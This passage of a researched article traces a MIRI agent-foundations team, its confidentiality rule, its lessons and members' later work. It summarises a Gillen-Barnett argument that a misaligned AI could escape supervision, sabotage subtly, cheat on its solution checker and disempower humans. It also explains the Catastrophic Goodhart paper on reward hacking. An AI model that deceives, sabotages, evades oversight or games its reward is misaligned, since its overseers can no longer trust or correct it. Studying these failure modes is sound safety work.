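MIRI had by then hired Lisa Thiergart to manage its research staff and projects. Posting as lisathiergart, she thanked the people who had spoken up and announced several reforms:

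- Soares was not managing any staff. New research staff would report to her by default and would not need to interact with him.
- If he ever wanted to manage researchers again, candidates would first see reports like those in the thread, talk to people who had worked with him and get his communication guide. They could then decide whether to accept.
- New staff working with him could start with a trial period. MIRI would support them if problems arose, for example with a different manager, a severance agreement or sessions with a therapist.
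- MIRI would write a communications policy for everyone, including Soares. She expected it to be vague, but hoped it would make problems easier to raise.

Thiergart said that Soares's exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour, and also that Soares cared deeply about his colleagues. The reforms meet the demand for warnings and give people a way out. They are less help to anyone who wants to learn Soares's way of thinking, which Barnett believed people could not learn from MIRI's public writing alone.

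### The confidentiality rule

The team worked inside what Kwa called a single "info bubble". As he understood it, they could share their own ideas at their discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. Soares also kept most of his specific ideas about how AI might work from the team, because those ideas were close to insights that could advance capabilities. He saw some benefit in telling them, but reasoned that they could do good work without these ideas if they were good at research, and that their chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought it likely, though not certain, that full access would have made the project more successful.

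One of the moderators compared this to the Manhattan Project, where staff worked on separate pieces without seeing the whole. Kwa said he had heard similar complaints from past MIRI employees, but his team's position was different because nobody had given them a concrete piece to work on. They had to solve some part of the problem more or less from scratch, without Soares's detailed picture of it.

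The moderator also asked how the team could tell which ideas were whose. If Soares described an abstract way of looking at a problem and someone used it to reach a new conclusion about agents, the conclusion would belong partly to each of them. Kwa agreed that this was difficult, because the point of the project was to absorb Soares's mindset, and they were also afraid of leaking it. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it drew on and where those had come from. This discouraged them from sharing at all.

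The fear was that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking was good for building powerful AI as well as for aligning it. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through them to OpenAI and speed up capabilities research there. Kwa came to think the team had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

A commenter called it an extraordinary thing to believe. In a reply under the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa defended it as unlikely but not extraordinary. MIRI had already produced unusual ideas such as logical induction, and many on the team felt they had learned a lot that year, so he gave the mindset a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, he guessed it had a 15% chance of spreading if they were careful, and 50% if they talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk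 of about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier in the project, when he was more confident in some of the methods, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which gives a risk of about 7% to 22.5%.

| Chance that the mindset is useful | Risk if the team is careful (15% chance of spreading) | Risk if it talks widely (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Kwa's later guess) | about 2% | 7.5% |
| 45% (his earlier guess) | about 7% | 22.5% |

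The worst case Kwa had in mind was a team that had little chance of a big success, perhaps because it was inexperienced, but whose openness created a 15% chance of a large boost to capabilities whether or not it succeeded. Such a project could easily do more harm than good on average.

Kwa stressed that every number was very rough, and that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims of this sort. Even if the numbers were right, being careful would have cut the risk by about five percentage points on the later guess and about sixteen on the earlier one. To judge whether the rule was worth it, you would also need to know how much harm a leak would do and how much the team would have gained from talking to people. A lower chance that the mindset is useful weakens the case for secrecy, but it also weakens the case for the project, because the mindset is less worth learning.

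Soares said his own belief was weaker than people assumed. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI capabilities if he put his mind to it, but he was not confident that any of them worked, and most ideas don't.

Kwa's alternative was to work openly until the team started producing impressive results, then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so they would have some warning. Their lack of progress also suggested that their secrets were not very dangerous, and it made outside advice more valuable. One reader objected that information does not work that way. Kwa conceded the point in theory, but answered that the machine learning field does not follow up everything it could deduce. He thought the team mainly needed to avoid publishing its first impressive paper. Until then, it could get feedback by talking to people or by posting its less dangerous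 ideas, as it had done once.

He admitted that this would work better for specific results than for a subtle mindset, where the balance would be trickier. That is a serious limitation, because the team worried mainly about the mindset. If the mindset was dangerous, it could have spread well before the team had any results to hide.

Gillen thought the requirements were basically reasonable, though he did not say why. Another commenter argued that people who doubt the danger, or find the rule too burdensome, can choose not to work with Soares and Yudkowsky. The same commenter had also heard that MIRI's secrecy was fairly paralysing for some people. Being free to decline makes the rule fairer to those who accept it, but it does not speed up their research.

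Part of the burden may have come from the misunderstanding about whose judgement the team should follow. Soares said he had tried to tell the whole team, on various occasions, to follow Hebbar's judgement, not his own. If so, Hebbar could have cleared ideas for sharing without consulting Soares. Kwa later corrected his account to say that Soares had insisted on approval only in a couple of cases. In practice, the team had preferred to ask Soares because he saw the risks differently. The team seems to have been more cautious than its agreement required.

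### Criticism from outside

Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had once worked at MIRI. In mid-September 2023, Kwa described the conversation as recent. He said that Shlegeris pointed out enough problems with the team's research and theory of change that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to lead to lots of easy discoveries. This undercut Kwa's most ambitious reason for joining, the hope that everyone else studying cognition was going about it badly. If its approach was not very different, an inexperienced team had little reason to expect to find what more experienced people had missed.

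Kwa did not say that the confidentiality rule had kept the team from talking to Shlegeris sooner, though it cannot have made doing so easier. Shlegeris needed to see finished work to make some of his criticisms, but his doubt about easy discoveries applied to the whole plan. The team could probably have asked an outsider about this doubt in the first few months without revealing much of what Soares had told them.

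## The lessons drawn, and what came after

Kwa's main lesson was that general research experience, which people gain over years, is real. Others had told him this, but after the project he believed it "in my heart". He also concluded that some fields are harder than others because it is harder to find an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and research that lacks either quality is useless. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, he called the team's subject "super unforgiving" for this reason, and thought anyone attempting it needs far more experience to have any hope of success.

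Kwa advised anyone in his old position to have a few years of research experience, to have read MIRI's curriculum, and to start with a better understanding of Soares's worldview than he had. Deep knowledge of another subject, such as modern machine learning or microeconomics, might help by bringing in new ideas.

Gillen agreed that experience would have been valuable but pointed out that this is always true. The year cannot show how much experience would have helped, since nearly everyone on the team lacked it. Experience alone is clearly not enough, because MIRI's senior researchers had given up on their own, larger programme in 2020.

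Kwa also thought it was reasonable to give up on a problem. He had talked to dozens of people at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and believed that the average author there would drop an opaque, intractable problem and work on something else that yielded a paper. Alignment researchers are less free to do this because they have a particular goal. But the problem may be too hard, or it may need simplifying assumptions that nobody can choose without better theory or more knowledge of how advanced AI will be built.

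People often call alignment preparadigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for a field whose researchers do not yet share an approach. Some conclude that these researchers should spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking to each other. Kwa instead took from Kuhn that a paradigm is just an approach that catches on because it has solved problems many people care about, including people who started with other approaches. On this view, researchers should find out which problems others consider important, then try to solve those problems in their own way.

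By this standard, Hebbar's team had little chance of founding a paradigm. It had no striking result, and its confidentiality rule discouraged the conversations in which its members would have learned what problems others wanted solved.

### Whether the field needs theory or data

Kwa split the case for deconfusion into two claims. He found it plausible that people can get much better at its early stage, where they look for a productive confusion to work on, although he had not managed it himself. He was more sceptical that a shortage of this skill is what holds alignment back. He thought agent foundations was progressing too slowly, and he guessed that alignment could succeed without its theory getting ahead of what people know about machine learning.

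He thought deconfusion might matter more in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Even there, he suspected that researchers should collect more data before trying to squeeze more insight out of what they had. He gave three examples from other sciences:

- Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would revolutionise their field much more than a theoretical breakthrough would. Interpretability researchers can already measure every artificial neuron, and in his view lack only the software.
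- Yudkowsky had praised Einstein for discovering relativity from very little data. Kwa thought it would have been easy with more, such as the drift of clocks on GPS satellites or the bending of light by distant galaxies.
- In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out the mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on a grid of cells and reasoned that heredity must be digital so that errors can be corrected, but he got no further. Crick, Franklin and Watson found the structure of DNA using X-ray data.

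Kwa took the DNA example from a talk by David Bau, an interpretability researcher. Kwa added that von Neumann would probably have found the idea of simple principles behind biochemistry as compelling as people now find the idea of simple principles behind intelligence. Yet theory alone never came close to letting anyone design a bacterium whose descendants can survive only on cellulose. Kwa therefore doubted that theory alone would get people far in designing an agent that will only ever want to maximise diamond.

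A commenter called aysja, who had studied neuroscience, disputed all three examples. Neuroscientists have collected data at finer and finer resolution for a hundred years, and many agree that they still understand very little. Aysja's explanation was that theory tells you which facts to collect. Aysja had once tried to find out whether the human cortex runs much the same algorithm everywhere. A huge number of papers described its structure, but almost none helped, because nobody knew how the structure relates to what the cortex computes.

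On relativity, aysja argued that new concepts look obvious only afterwards. Darwin, for example, took more than a year to get from breeders selecting animals to the idea that nature selects them too. On DNA, aysja pointed out that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had predicted some of its basic features in *What Is Life?* (1944). He called the hereditary material an aperiodic crystal, reasoning that it must be stable like a crystal but not repetitive, because a repeating pattern could not carry much information. Watson and Crick both credited his ideas with guiding their search, at a time when many biologists expected the hereditary molecule to be a protein.

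Another commenter objected that DNA is not crystallised inside cells. That counts against Schrödinger's wording more than against aysja's point that the experimenters knew where to look because of a theoretical idea.

Kwa changed his mind about much of this. He had assumed that the hard part of special relativity was finding the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate measurements made by observers in relative motion, which clock drift would have made obvious. But Lorentz developed them between 1892 and 1904, and the theory still required Einstein's work in 1905. Kwa also accepted that Schrödinger's contribution mattered, and that good theory guides experiments early in a field's history.

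He did not accept that biology still mainly lacks theory. Biologists know dozens of genes that can cause cancer and many ways that organisms defend themselves against it. A cure seems more likely to come from experiments and engineering, as mRNA vaccines mostly did, than from a unified theory. In his revised view, a field can work on instruments, experiments or deconfusion, and each yields less the more work the field has already put into it. Deconfusion is most useful early on, and physics and biology have passed that stage.

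Kwa could not place AI on this scale. People are still confused about basic concepts such as agency, which suggests that the field is young and deconfusion is valuable. But machine learning is already huge and has done impressive things mostly through engineering. He thought engineering might be enough to build human-level AI but that aligning it would take theory. Nobody knew whether intelligence is as messy as cancer or has a simple structure.

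His neuron example supports aysja's position more than he acknowledged. If researchers can already record everything in an artificial network and still cannot explain much of what it does, they need someone to decide what the software should look for, not more measurement. This does not vindicate the team's way of working, though. Schrödinger's idea was useful because experimenters could act on it within a few years, and the team never reached that point.

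### Capabilities against alignment

Raemon worried that people would decide theoretical alignment work was hopeless and move to machine learning research that mostly advances capabilities. Kwa replied that these people might think alignment is easier, and drew a diagram to show why that would change their choice.

The graph's horizontal axis shows progress towards human-level AI, and its vertical axis shows progress on alignment. A long arrow represents a research agenda that makes a lot of progress on alignment but also makes AI much more capable. A tiny arrow represents a slower agenda that adds much less to AI capabilities. Two horizontal lines mark different guesses about how much alignment progress is required. If the lower guess is correct, the faster agenda makes enough progress before human-level AI arrives, and looks much better. If the higher guess is correct, human-level AI arrives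 first, and the faster agenda does more harm than good.

Kwa gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose human-level AI is ten units of capability away, and the faster agenda adds two units of capability for every unit of alignment. If alignment takes three units, the agenda finishes it after adding six units of capability, four short of human-level AI. If alignment takes eight units, the agenda would have to add sixteen units of capability, so human-level AI arrives when only five of the eight units of alignment are done.

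Two researchers can therefore agree about everything an agenda will produce and still disagree about whether anyone should pursue it. Kwa doubted Soares's claim that alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems humanity has solved. He thought the difficulty of problems roughly follows a power law, with a few enormously harder than the rest, so past successes are weak evidence of how hard the next problem will be. He still considered the claim reasonable if people can try several designs and only have to solve the engineering.

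The diagram covers only what a researcher's own work adds. Other people are advancing capabilities too, so the slower agenda also fails unless it finishes before they do or someone slows them down.

### Gillen and Barnett's argument

At the end of the project, Gillen still wanted to work on what he and Kwa called the "conceptually fucked" problems, such as formalising what an abstraction is, because he thought others neglected them. He planned to practise on similar but easier problems, such as giving a small simulated agent a goal it cannot directly observe, without building in a set of concepts already known to be correct. The practice would also test whether he was good at such problems, so that he would know when to give up.

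Barnett was less settled. He thought this might be almost the only kind of technical research that helps if MIRI's picture was right, but that it was far less valuable if the picture was wrong. He was also more hopeful than Soares about persuading other alignment researchers, because he thought that if you are correct about something, you should be able to talk to people and convince them.

On 26 January 2024 the two of them published a long attempt to do so, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. It is the closest to the write-up of the sharp left turn that Barnett had once imagined, though tied more closely to how companies train AI and what they want it to do. Kwa, Lucassen, Larsen and Soares all gave feedback, but the views were the two authors' own and not MIRI's. The argument has six steps.

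1. People will want AI to do hard, novel science, on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. You can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance, and many of the obstacles will be new.
2. An AI that can do this must be approximately consequentialist. It cannot have memorised a response to every obstacle, so it has to recognise the outcome it is after and work out a way there as problems come up. It does not have to do so perfectly, and it may also follow rules about how to act.
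3. The AI will have to learn facts and skills that were not in its training, as the Manhattan Project's scientists had to invent new methods of calculation. It must largely direct this learning itself, because waiting for humans to understand each step would slow it to human speed.
4. Developers train AI by adjusting it according to its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.
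5. It is hard to get safe, useful work out of a misaligned AI by supervising it. Escape may be no harder than the research itself, and subtle sabotage is easier.
6. A misaligned AI this capable would compete with humans for resources and have a strong reason to disempower them.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. In one example, developers train an AI to solve puzzles and penalise it for hacking the program that checks its solutions, hoping it learns not to cheat. But the training might instead give it a false belief that hacking does not work. The AI then behaves just as well until it learns more about the world and corrects the belief, after which it may start to cheat. This mechanism is more specific than the one Soares had offered in his story about OpenMind. It also shows why the third step matters, since an AI that keeps learning can undo whatever its good behaviour depended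 on.

One objection is that the AI might have modest goals that it could satisfy without harming anyone. Gillen and Barnett answer that developers cannot reliably produce such a goal, and that a task like curing cancer needs some ambition. They expect the AI's goals to have many parts, and at least some of these to keep motivating it after the task is done. This answer depends on the fourth step, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks training shapes goals fairly well.

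That step is also the easiest to dispute. Many goals fit the training, but training may strongly favour some of them over others. Gillen and Barnett mention the question of which goals it favours, usually called inductive bias, but leave it to other work. So they have shown several ways that training could go wrong, but not that it probably will.

They also think their disagreement with people who hope to supervise AI using other AI is mostly about how intelligent and general a system has to be to do hard research. If weaker systems can do the work, the argument does not apply to them. The two authors were fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but thought some sections probably contained mistakes, possibly ones that would dramatically change the conclusions.

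### Kwa's later research

Kwa wanted projects with better feedback loops. He was most excited about interpretability and about control, which means getting useful work from an AI safely even if it is misaligned. He hoped to start with clean, tractable computer science and work up to "mildly confused" concepts. According to his biography at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he did interpretability research through MATS after MIRI. He then joined METR.

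His clearest result on alignment is about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. In May 2023 he and Drake Thomas posted *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, about what happens if you select very hard for a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. Kwa was then on quarter time at MIRI, and nobody in the dialogue counts the post among the team's work. In 2024 he, Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso extended the idea to training language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference.

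Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts what people will like. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. The paper shows that this protection can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

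To see why, suppose the model gives an answer with an enormous reward *t* a small fraction *p* of the time and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about *p* × *t* to its average reward. If the original model gave such answers with probability *q*, the KL divergence is roughly *p* × log(*p*/*q*). Now keep the added reward fixed at 10 and make *t* larger:

| Reward *t* of the rare answer | How often the model gives it (*p*) | KL divergence if *q* = 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if *q* = e^(−*t*) (light tail) |
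|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 0.16 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.0003 | about 10 |

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the model can get the extra reward while hardly changing from the original. Its answers are no better than before if the enormous rewards come from errors. With a light-tailed reward, the penalty for getting the extra reward does not shrink. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can make the answers as good as you like.

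The authors then tested some real reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so this failure was not an immediate danger for those models. They warned that future sources of reward might differ. The work had a question precise enough to prove something about and a quantity to measure, both of which Kwa had lacked at MIRI.

At METR, Kwa was the first author of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS. The researchers timed skilled people on tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, mostly in software, and tested AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time humans took, and used it to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length was about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven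 months since 2019. The tasks had clear criteria for success, so the measure is less informative about the open-ended research the MIRI team had attempted.

On his profile, Kwa jokingly calls himself "Head of linear regression" at METR. By September 2026 he had moved to OpenAI, where the team had once feared its ideas would end up. His posts that year were about how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he forecast that AI would automate 99% of that work by about 2032.

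### The rest of the team, and MIRI's change of strategy

Gillen describes himself on his LessWrong profile as an independent researcher working on ontology identification, the problem of finding human concepts within an AI's own concepts, so he has stayed closest to the questions the team ended with. Hebbar and Lucassen went to Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris's organisation, which works on control. Larsen turned to policy and forecasting and co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

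MIRI changed direction too, announcing in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that it had made the shift during 2023. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

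Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuading people, because the public and policymakers had reacted more reasonably to warnings of extinction than it had predicted, and the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a statement calling the risk a global priority. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. None of his reasons concerned Hebbar's project.

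The announcement kept technical alignment research as a lower priority, and the staff disagreed about its value. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Thiergart, the research manager, thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more experimental work and more technical arguments aimed at regulators and decision-makers in AI companies.

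The agent foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. MIRI's best-known work since then has been *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares for general readers. MIRI still has a technical governance research group, which studies, for example, how countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. In 2023, Barnett had wondered whether to give up technical alignment for communications and politics. He stayed on, and his forum profile lists his job as "Technical AI Governance research at MIRI".
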